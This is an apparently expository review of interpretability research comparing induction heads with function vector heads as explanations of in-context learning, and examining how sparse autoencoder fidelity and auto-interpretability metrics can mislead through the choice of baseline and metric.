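Literal copying can't complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because "Cairo" does not appear in it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing, and patched the average back in, one head at a time:

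function vector score = P(right answer) with the head patched − P(right answer) on the shuffled prompt

They averaged this score over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads to make a "function vector" for each task. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. These figures cover six tasks, and only questions GPT-J could answer when given ten correct examples.

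### Two quantities with one name

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, and measure it by a model's accuracy after it has seen a few examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier ordinary text becomes to predict as the model reads more of it. A token's loss is −log P(token), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Yin and Steinhardt call the resulting measure the token-loss difference:

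token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

Olsson and colleagues called this measure the in-context learning score and subtracted in the opposite order. They said the literature defined in-context learning both by general loss and by performance on few-shot tasks, and they chose loss because it doesn't depend on a selection of tasks. They acknowledged that loss doesn't isolate specific behaviours, but wrote that it correlates with few-shot performance on average.

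Olsson and colleagues found good evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower a model's loss is at position 500 than at position 50. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, showed no jump until Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make such heads possible. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the difference.

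"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is more cautious about large models, saying only that induction heads "might" be responsible for most of their in-context learning. The paper covers 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it reports ablations only for the small ones and calls the evidence for large models correlational.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reported a result suggesting that the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is a poor guide to few-shot ability. This difference was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although larger models are generally much better at learning tasks from examples. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which this measure leaves out.

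### Twelve models and two rankings

Yin and Steinhardt tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to identify function vector heads and another 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. They ablated 1% to 20% of each model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring. They replaced the heads' outputs with means because zeros can cause unnatural activations.

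Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and vice versa. Ablating a large share of the heads with high induction scores therefore also removes many with high function vector scores. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations of each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other.

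| Model size | Harm to few-shot accuracy | Harm to token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | Similar for both kinds of head at 70M | Neither kind clearly worse than random heads below 160M |
| Larger models | Greater for function vector heads, by a margin that grows with size | Greater for induction heads above 345M, by a margin that shrinks with size |

Without the control, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. With the control, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still reduced it greatly. The few-shot results were similar when Yin and Steinhardt replaced outputs with zeros or with another head's output.

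An invented example shows how an ablation can do serious damage without changing the token-loss difference:

| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

Removing the function vector heads hurts the model's performance at both positions more than removing the induction heads does. But the harm is the same at both positions, so it cancels out in the difference between them.

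In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in real models. They repeated the ablations on three 3-billion-parameter designs: a standard model, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one that runs some layers twice. All three showed Yin and Steinhardt's split between the two measures. Kapl and colleagues also plotted the harm at each position. After the first few tokens, the harm from removing function vector heads largely levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing.

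In the standard model, with 9% of heads ablated, the function vector heads remained more important late in the text. Someone who measured the loss at late positions, instead of the difference between late and early positions, would therefore rank function vector heads first on ordinary text too. As the models trained, few-shot performance improved, but the token-loss difference fell because early predictions improved more than later ones. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't say how much these results vary between training runs.

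### Why earlier studies favoured induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work to the metric, the correlation between the two kinds of head, and the size of the models. They consider the metric most important. Their data support this for the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, since changing only the metric reverses the ranking of the heads in the larger models.

The choice of metric can't explain every conflict, however. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also tested few-shot performance but found that induction heads mattered. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered performance on tasks with two possible answers by up to 18.3%, compared with at most 5.8% for random heads.

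Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that score highly on both measures. This is plausible, but their control makes no difference at 1% in the seven models where the top 2% groups don't overlap, because there are no shared heads to leave intact. Whether it would matter in Llama-3-8B depends on the overlap in that model, which they did not test. The choice of tasks may also have contributed. When a task has only two possible answers, ten examples will almost always include the right one, so copying can help.

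The control also favours function vector heads. Researchers identify these heads by their effect on few-shot answers, but identify induction heads by where they attend. A head that uses induction to help with few-shot tasks may get a high function vector score, in which case the control leaves that head intact. So the control shows that large models can do without heads that specialise in induction, but not that induction contributes nothing, especially as accuracy is a discrete metric and can miss smaller contributions. Yin and Steinhardt consider whether function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, but object that ablating function vector heads with low induction scores also hurts performance a lot.

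The conflict varies with model size. Both trends in the first table above favour function vector heads as models grow, so these heads might come first on both measures in a large enough model. Neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Kapl and colleagues tested a model that large.

### Whether either claim was wrong

Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference measure different things, so more prompts and longer texts would not reconcile them. Olsson and colleagues' claim about induction heads, which concerns the token-loss difference, holds up well for small models without MLPs and remains open for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than function vector heads do, but this doesn't show that induction heads account for most of it. The mistake was to treat evidence about the token-loss difference as an explanation of few-shot learning. Yin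 and Steinhardt's claim that function vector heads drive in-context learning likewise applies only to few-shot accuracy.

To separate copying from few-shot learning, Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its loss on every token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier repeated pair, which was 31.7% of all tokens. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%. Some of the normal model's few-shot accuracy had therefore come from copying.

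The token-loss difference jumped during training in the normal model and got worse in the other model. But Şahin and colleagues found no jump in the normal model when they used only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, and the other model did at least as well on these texts. This is strong evidence that the usual token-loss difference mainly reflects copying. The few-shot comparison is less certain because both models were weak at many of the tasks.

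Yin and Steinhardt saw many function vector heads start out as induction heads and never saw the reverse, so they suggested that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. In Şahin and colleagues' model, function vector heads developed even though only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score of 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Function vector heads can therefore develop without a sudden wave of strong induction heads, though weaker ones may still help.

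The term "induction head" can also have a broader meaning. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical, and they found one that helps translate between languages. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a finding that function vector heads largely overlap (r = 0.82) with "symbolic induction" heads, which apply induction to abstract variables. If these count as induction heads, the two explanations of few-shot learning are much closer than they appear from Yin and Steinhardt's scores.

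### Few-shot performance is not one quantity either

The importance of induction heads varies between tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. Ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. An average over 19 tasks therefore depends on how many of them benefit from copying.

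Even on a single task, removing attention heads can move accuracy and probability in opposite directions. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads in three Pythia models that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples. Some of these heads support the right answer and others suppress it. On one task in Pythia-410M, removing the supporting heads lowered the right answer's average log-probability advantage over the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups changed it by almost nothing, so a small effect from ablating a group doesn't mean its members have little effect. On a second task in the same model, removing both groups lowered the average advantage by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

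## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction error or effect on the model's loss

Unlike attention heads, which are part of a model's architecture, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have to be learned, so researchers first need to know how accurately the SAE describes the network. They can compare the SAE's output with the original activation, or replace the activation with that output and measure how much the model's predictions change. An SAE can do well on one check and badly on the other.

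### Five measures of an SAE

An SAE receives an activation x, such as the residual stream at one token, and returns a reconstruction x̂. Researchers usually report some of these statistics:

- L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Accurate reconstruction is easier with more active latents, so researchers usually compare SAEs at a similar L0.
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.
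- Explained variance is 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − mean‖²). It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the mean activation.
- Loss recovered is the share of the damage from an ablation that the reconstruction avoids: (ablated loss − loss with x̂) / (ablated loss − intact loss).
- KL divergence after substitution measures how far the model's predictions with x̂ lie from its predictions with x.

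The last two can disagree because loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitution changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the one that came next, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL divergence for this reason. One reader replied that changes among the wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain. Gurnee answered that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens the model considered unlikely.

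### Why a small error can matter

MSE weights errors equally in every direction of activation space, although some directions affect the model's output more than others. In a hypothetical example, an activation varies in two directions. The first has a variance of 100 and no effect on the output, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines which name the model produces. An SAE that reproduces the first direction perfectly and drops the second explains 99% of the variance but loses the information that determines the name. An SAE that reproduces the second perfectly and misses a tenth of the variance in the first explains only 90% but leaves the output unchanged.

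According to Olmo, Wilson and colleagues in *Features that Make a Difference*, training sparse autoencoders on activations alone biases them towards neglecting features that have small activations but strongly influence the output.

Real models can be even more lopsided than the invented one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the single direction with the most variance from all the others:

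| Model | Variance in one direction | Unexplained variance, total | Unexplained variance, all other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% |

The Qwen SAE is nearly perfect by the usual measure and the best of the three SAEs, but it fails to reconstruct a third of the variance outside the one dominant direction, which is the worst result of the three.

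### The baseline for loss recovered

Loss recovered takes the rest of the model into account, but it also depends on what counts as 0%. Suppose that the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and that substituting the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12 and setting it to its mean gives a loss of 5, the two scores are:

zero ablation: (12 − 3.2) / (12 − 3.0) = 8.8 / 9.0 = 98%

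mean ablation: (5 − 3.2) / (5 − 3.0) = 1.8 / 2.0 = 90%

Both scores correspond to the same 0.2-nat rise in loss, meaning the model typically gives the right token about 18% less probability than before. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Zeroing a single MLP layer may raise the loss very little. If it raised the loss to just 3.4, the same 0.2-nat rise would score 50%.

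The ablation baseline can therefore reverse a ranking of SAEs. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate SAE at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The layer 2 reconstruction raised the loss less than the layer 1 reconstruction (0.075 against 0.099), but it recovered a smaller share of the loss added by ablation (98.3% against 98.7%), because ablation raised the loss less at layer 2.

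An SAE can also score well against zero ablation even when its reconstructions severely impair the model's performance on a task. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, reports a loss recovered that is fairly competitive with work on text-only models. But when reconstructions replaced the activations at every token, accuracy on questions about images fell to near chance. According to the paper, this is probably because the SAE was trained mainly on image captions, which differ from the test questions.

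### The dispute over "pathological" errors

Whether a KL divergence is large also depends on what it is compared with. Gurnee chose a natural comparison, a random vector at the same distance from the original activation as the reconstruction. This shows how much damage an error of that size should do.

Gurnee tested this on 2 million tokens with SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream, replacing the activations at one layer at a time. Depending on the layer, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the SAE's reconstructions as with the random vectors. The loss also rose 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times as high.

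SAEs tend to return vectors that are too short, but this did not explain the result, because rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction had almost no effect. Errors compounding across tokens did not fully explain it either, since the ratio was still above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. At many tokens, the reconstruction did about as much damage as the 500 random vectors it was compared with, but at many others it did far more.

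Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, but noted a possible flaw in the baseline. The random vectors were isotropic (every direction was equally likely), while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the model ignored half of the dimensions, half of a random perturbation's squared length would fall in them. For small perturbations, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so an error of the same length confined to the dimensions that matter would have twice the effect. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to ignore 78% of the dimensions.

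Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation by comparing five kinds of perturbation:

| Baseline | Direction of the perturbation | Subtracts the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any direction, all equally likely | No |
| Generated difference | A generated activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real difference | Another real activation minus the original | Yes |
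| Generated mixture | One generated activation minus another | No |
| Real mixture | One real activation minus another, neither of them the original | No |

The generated activations are random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so they vary most in the same directions.

Earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel used the two difference baselines. These make an unfair comparison because each perturbation adds something new but also weakens everything the model had represented at that token, whereas adding an SAE latent's direction does not. Moving a fraction t of the way from the original activation x to a target gives (1 − t)x + t × target. Two activations at the layer Lee and Heimersheim studied are about 82 units apart on average, so a typical perturbation of 41 units would halve every feature in the original. As expected, both difference baselines changed the output more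 than the corresponding mixtures did.

Comparing SAE reconstructions with the mixtures removed much of the anomaly. The reconstructions still produced a much higher KL divergence than isotropic noise, as Gurnee had found, but it was generally closer to that of the mixtures. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. It made little difference whether the mixtures used real or generated activations.

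The mixture baseline doesn't perfectly match SAE errors either. When an SAE misses a feature, its error subtracts part of the original activation, as the difference baselines do. A fair baseline for such errors may lie between the mixture and difference baselines. If so, the mixture baseline makes SAEs look slightly worse than it should.

Lee and Heimersheim warn against "relying solely on the mean as a summary statistic". They averaged KL divergence over 2 million tokens, assuming that more important directions change the output more on average. When they looked at individual tokens, real and generated mixtures still generally had more effect than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear. The shape of the curve may also matter, because the output typically changes little under small perturbations and then more steeply as they grow.

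The two comparisons use different baselines, so more data would not settle the dispute. Gurnee's shows that SAE errors do more harm than unstructured noise, and this result stands. Lee and Heimersheim's suggests that, at least at layer 6, the errors are not unusually harmful compared with other changes that resemble real activations. The SAE's KL divergence is the same in both comparisons, so Lee and Heimersheim's better baseline doesn't make the SAE any more faithful. The errors also aren't random, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

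One reader of Gurnee's post took the high KL divergence as tentative evidence for SAEs. On this view, the model filters out small noise spread over many directions but responds to changes concentrated on the few features it uses. An SAE that found the right features but got their strengths wrong would then make harmful errors. Gurnee objected that nearly all reconstructions should then be worse than random vectors, but many were not.

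### Training on the output instead

If reconstruction errors matter only through their effect on predictions, researchers can train the SAE to minimize that effect. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares three training objectives, all of which keep the usual penalty for using many latents at once.

- A local SAE, the standard kind, minimises the MSE at its own layer.
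- An end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction.
- An end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction minimises the same KL divergence plus the MSE at all later layers.

For a detailed comparison at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they picked one SAE of each kind with a similar effect on the loss:

| SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
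|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE raised the model's loss by about as much as the local SAE while using 40% as many active latents. At a similar L0, the end-to-end SAE raised the loss by 0.099 (39.7 active latents) and the local SAE raised it by 0.228 (42.8 active latents). But the end-to-end SAE's reconstruction error was much worse at every later layer, so which SAE is better depends on whether they are judged by MSE or by their effect on the loss at a given L0.

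At least some of the high MSE comes from errors in directions that the model uses, because the activations in later layers also differ from the originals. Braun and colleagues point out that the reconstruction may lead the model to similar predictions by a different route. This is a serious problem for anyone tracing a circuit through those layers, but not for someone who only needs the predictions. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries seem to produce the same output. The third kind of SAE largely avoids both problems. Its latents were similar across starting points, and its errors in later layers were close to those of the local SAE.

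A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder would learn similar latents from a different random seed. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when training compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the learned dictionary still depends heavily on the seed.

Braun and colleagues considered whether optimising the evaluation metric makes it less informative, but argued that the metric is a reasonable target because an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on MSE and then briefly, for 25 million tokens, on both MSE and KL divergence, which reduced the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. A very small, rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of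 this improvement. Much of the damage therefore came from a simple error, and a large improvement in loss need not mean that the SAE has found better features.

Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The loss was nearly the same as with the combined objective, but the MSE was much worse. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored lower than other SAEs on several interpretability benchmarks, despite a similar effect on the loss.

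Lee and Heimersheim tested the latents of all three kinds of SAE more directly. They took latents that were not active in a text, added their directions to the activations, and measured the resulting KL divergence. End-to-end latents had the smallest effect, although they should have the largest if end-to-end training finds the features that matter most to the model. For small perturbations, local latents had the largest effect and the third kind fell in between. The difference between those two shrank as the perturbations grew.

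Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over all directions, which makes them more like isotropic noise. They add that their comparison may be unfair because they chose SAEs with a similar L0, from 27.5 to 31.4. Within each kind of SAE, latents from SAEs with a higher L0 had less effect. Matching the SAEs by loss would pair the end-to-end SAE with a local one of much higher L0, whose latents would probably have less effect than those tested. The test also doesn't measure how much a latent matters in the texts where it is normally active, which is closer to what Braun and colleagues claimed.

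### A reconstruction that predicts better than the original

Zeng and colleagues report a more extreme disagreement between metrics. For each token, their method, ScopeSAE, uses gradients to estimate which layer from 3 to 11 contributes most to predicting the next token. It then trains one SAE on all the selected activations. The table compares it with a standard SAE at layer 11 and with RouteSAE, which learns to choose a layer that is easy to reconstruct. All three use 64 active latents.

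| SAE | Change in loss | Normalised MSE | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 0.24 | 495 |
| Standard (TopK) | +0.10 | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 0.17 | 83 |

The model predicts text better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with its own activations, so loss recovered is 103%. ScopeSAE has the worst MSE and KL divergence of the three. Zeng and colleagues attribute both scores to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't help to predict the next token. In their account, this moves the reconstruction away from the original activation, which raises the MSE. It also moves probability towards the right token and so away from the model's original predictions, which raises the KL divergence.

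The method chooses layers using the token that actually comes next, which could leak the answer, but the loss still fell by 0.21 when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead. Applying the same selection to ordinary SAEs trained at each layer raised the loss by 0.08, so selection alone doesn't produce the drop. They also found the drop in three other models, and across three training runs in the main one.

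The two main tests of the mechanism are less informative. One splits the SAE's error into a part along the gradient of the correct token's log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33. But nearly all of the error is perpendicular, so this almost restores the original activation, which was already known to give a higher loss than the reconstruction.

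In the other test, they fine-tuned the SAE to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 and the improvement in loss disappeared. The improvement would disappear whatever its cause, because a reconstruction that gives the same predictions as the original model must have the same loss.

Their results for individual tokens help narrow down the explanation. The loss fell by 0.44 where the model's first choice was right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. This is what would happen if the reconstruction simply made the model more confident. Multiplying all the original logits by a constant slightly above 1 would test this. If that lowered the loss as much, there would be no need to suppose that the SAE had removed anything unhelpful. It would also help to compare how often the first choice is right with and without the reconstruction, since added confidence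 alone can't increase this.

A more direct test of the claim about KL divergence would split it into two parts:

KL = KL for "right token or not" + P(not the right token) × KL among the other tokens

If Zeng and colleagues are right, most of the divergence should be in the first part, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Their formula for KL divergence appears to add up all 512 tokens of a text, so 495 would be about 0.97 nats per token. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, lowering the loss by 0.44 raises that probability to 0.78. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, this change produces a KL divergence of only 0.18 nats. The real changes vary from token to token, so a calculation from averages isn't conclusive, but most of the divergence may come from changes in the relative probabilities of the wrong tokens.

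The intact model's loss also needs checking. Based on the reported figures, it is about 3.98 for a model with over a billion parameters. GPT-2 small, with about a tenth as many, had a loss of 3.14 on web text in Braun and colleagues' evaluation. The two losses are not directly comparable because the texts and tokens differ, but something in the set-up may have impaired the larger model. If so, a reconstruction could lower the loss just by undoing that impairment. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the reported fall in loss is 1.15 nats, which more than triples the typical probability of the right token.

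*DLM-Scope* (2026) had already reported reconstructions that lower the loss, in some shallow layers of diffusion language models, although Zeng and colleagues believed nobody had. The earlier report makes the effect more credible but doesn't support any particular explanation of it.

Even if the explanation is right, the high KL divergence still counts against ScopeSAE as a description of the original model. A circuit that scores 150% has the same problem, because it does the task better than the network it is supposed to explain. This is a fault if researchers want an account of what the model computes, but not if they want features that are useful for prediction.

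### How recent releases report fidelity

Recent large collections of SAEs tend to report both kinds of measure, but they differ on which comes first. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the change in loss ahead of explained variance, on the grounds that explained variance ignores how errors affect the model. *DLM-Scope* reports explained variance and the change in loss for each layer and over a range of L0 values. A plain change in loss doesn't require a choice between zero and mean ablation.

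Papers still report loss recovered against zero ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it alongside relative reconstruction error. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also uses the zero baseline in its benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, though it calls the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluation.

Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025, *Gemma Scope 2*) trained these SAEs on MSE, then fine-tuned a few on a weighted sum of MSE and KL divergence. Anyone comparing how two SAEs from the release affect the model's loss therefore needs to know whether both were fine-tuned.

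Explained variance also needs a baseline when SAEs do different tasks. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) includes SAEs that predict a neighbouring piece of text, which is harder than reconstructing their input. It divides each SAE's explained variance by that of a reference predictor with the same inputs and targets, so that a low score reflects a poor SAE rather than a difficult task.

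## Whether sparse autoencoder quality scores measure quality

Fidelity metrics measure how much of an activation an SAE preserves, but not whether its latents represent anything. Researchers use other scores for that, and have often taken a high score as evidence that an SAE has found features the model uses. They can test this assumption by replacing the learned structure with random numbers to see whether the scores fall, or by checking whether the scores rank SAEs consistently.

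### How a language model grades a latent

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model describe them and then test the descriptions. SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, computes its auto-interpretability score in four steps:

1. Collect passages in which the latent is active, favouring those where it is most active, and mark the tokens on which it fires.
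2. Have GPT-4o mini write a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
3. Give a second model the description and 14 unmarked passages, of which four activate the latent, and have it predict which ones do.
4. Average the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 randomly chosen latents.

Researchers call this kind of test "detection". In a variant called "fuzzing", some tokens in the test passages are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on them. Both take less compute than the original method, in which a model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token.

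The meaning of a score depends on the mix of passages. In SAEBench, 10 of the 14 passages are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 71%. If half the passages were activating, the same judge would score 50%. A score of 80% is therefore much less impressive on SAEBench than on an evenly split test.

### Tests with labelled concepts

Sparse probing starts from a label, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers find the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the label, train a simple classifier on those latents alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. If one latent is enough for high accuracy, the SAE has probably isolated something close to the concept. The original version in SAEBench has 35 tasks from five datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets.

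Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether researchers can delete a concept by deleting latents. They train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier partly learns gender. Then they set the N latents most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

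If removal raises accuracy from 65% to 77%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as dentists, architects and attorneys, with a classifier for each. Removing the latents for dentists should damage the dentist classifier and leave the others alone:

TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

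RAVEL tests edits to the language model itself. Researchers copy the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

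### Latents in a network with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
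| Re-randomised without embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | As trained |
| Step 0 | The model's starting values before training | Starting values |
| Noise control | As trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

In the noise control, a word has no stable representation, so an SAE has little to learn. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. They used the AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 regardless of the mix of correct and incorrect examples.

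The noise control scored close to 0.5. The random networks scored much closer to the trained network than to the control, and in the largest model their scores overlapped with the trained network's. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models. Detection scores and measures of reconstruction such as explained variance showed a similar pattern. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much data made little difference.

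Auto-interpretability scores also did not distinguish some very poor SAEs from better ones. In Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tried SAEs with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and four active latents per token. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than with the usual settings, but auto-interpretability scores were similar. An SAE's latents can therefore be easy to describe even when the SAE leaves out most of the activation.

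There is a simple reason to expect interpretable latents in a random network. Even random embeddings give each token its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

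The directions have changed, but the same few strengths still describe the activation. An SAE can therefore find a latent for one word even in an untrained network. For example, Heap and colleagues found a latent that fired on "trainers" at layer 12 of the largest step-0 model. Their experiments with small random networks suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser, but they don't show which effect matters more.

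To separate single-word latents from more abstract ones, they measured token entropy. They took the passages in which a latent was most active, added up its activation on each distinct token, and converted the totals into shares p:

entropy = − sum over tokens of p(token) × log p(token)

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained networks, where researchers expect more abstract features, but stayed lower in the random networks.

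High entropy alone doesn't indicate quality. The noise control also had high entropy, because its latents fired on many unrelated tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version differed from the random versions in that some of its latents had both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. In the random versions, latents that fired on more tokens generally had worse descriptions. An average over all latents hides this difference, because a good description of a latent for a single word raises the average as much as a good description of a latent for an idea.

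Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary and say that it doesn't measure abstractness directly. They argue that an average auto-interpretability score can't establish that SAEs find anything extra in trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had reached what looks like the opposite result in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found the latents much less interpretable when the transformer's weights were random. Many of the random network's latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX, and the team could not interpret them.

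Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two networks, and note that the gap they measured was also larger in small models. The studies may conflict less than they seem to. Both found many single-token latents in random networks. These latents are easy to describe, so the networks' average scores could be close even if a person looking for richer concepts saw a large difference.

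Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, comparing the trained model with its step-0 version. Sparse probing and SCR scores were much higher for the trained model, while auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher. They used detection instead of fuzzing, which may account for some of the difference from Heap and colleagues' results.

The probing result is partly due to the networks rather than the SAEs. A classifier with access to the residual stream reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one, so an SAE had less to find in the random model. But the random model's SAEs did no better than classifiers that used residual stream values directly, which suggests that the SAEs added little.

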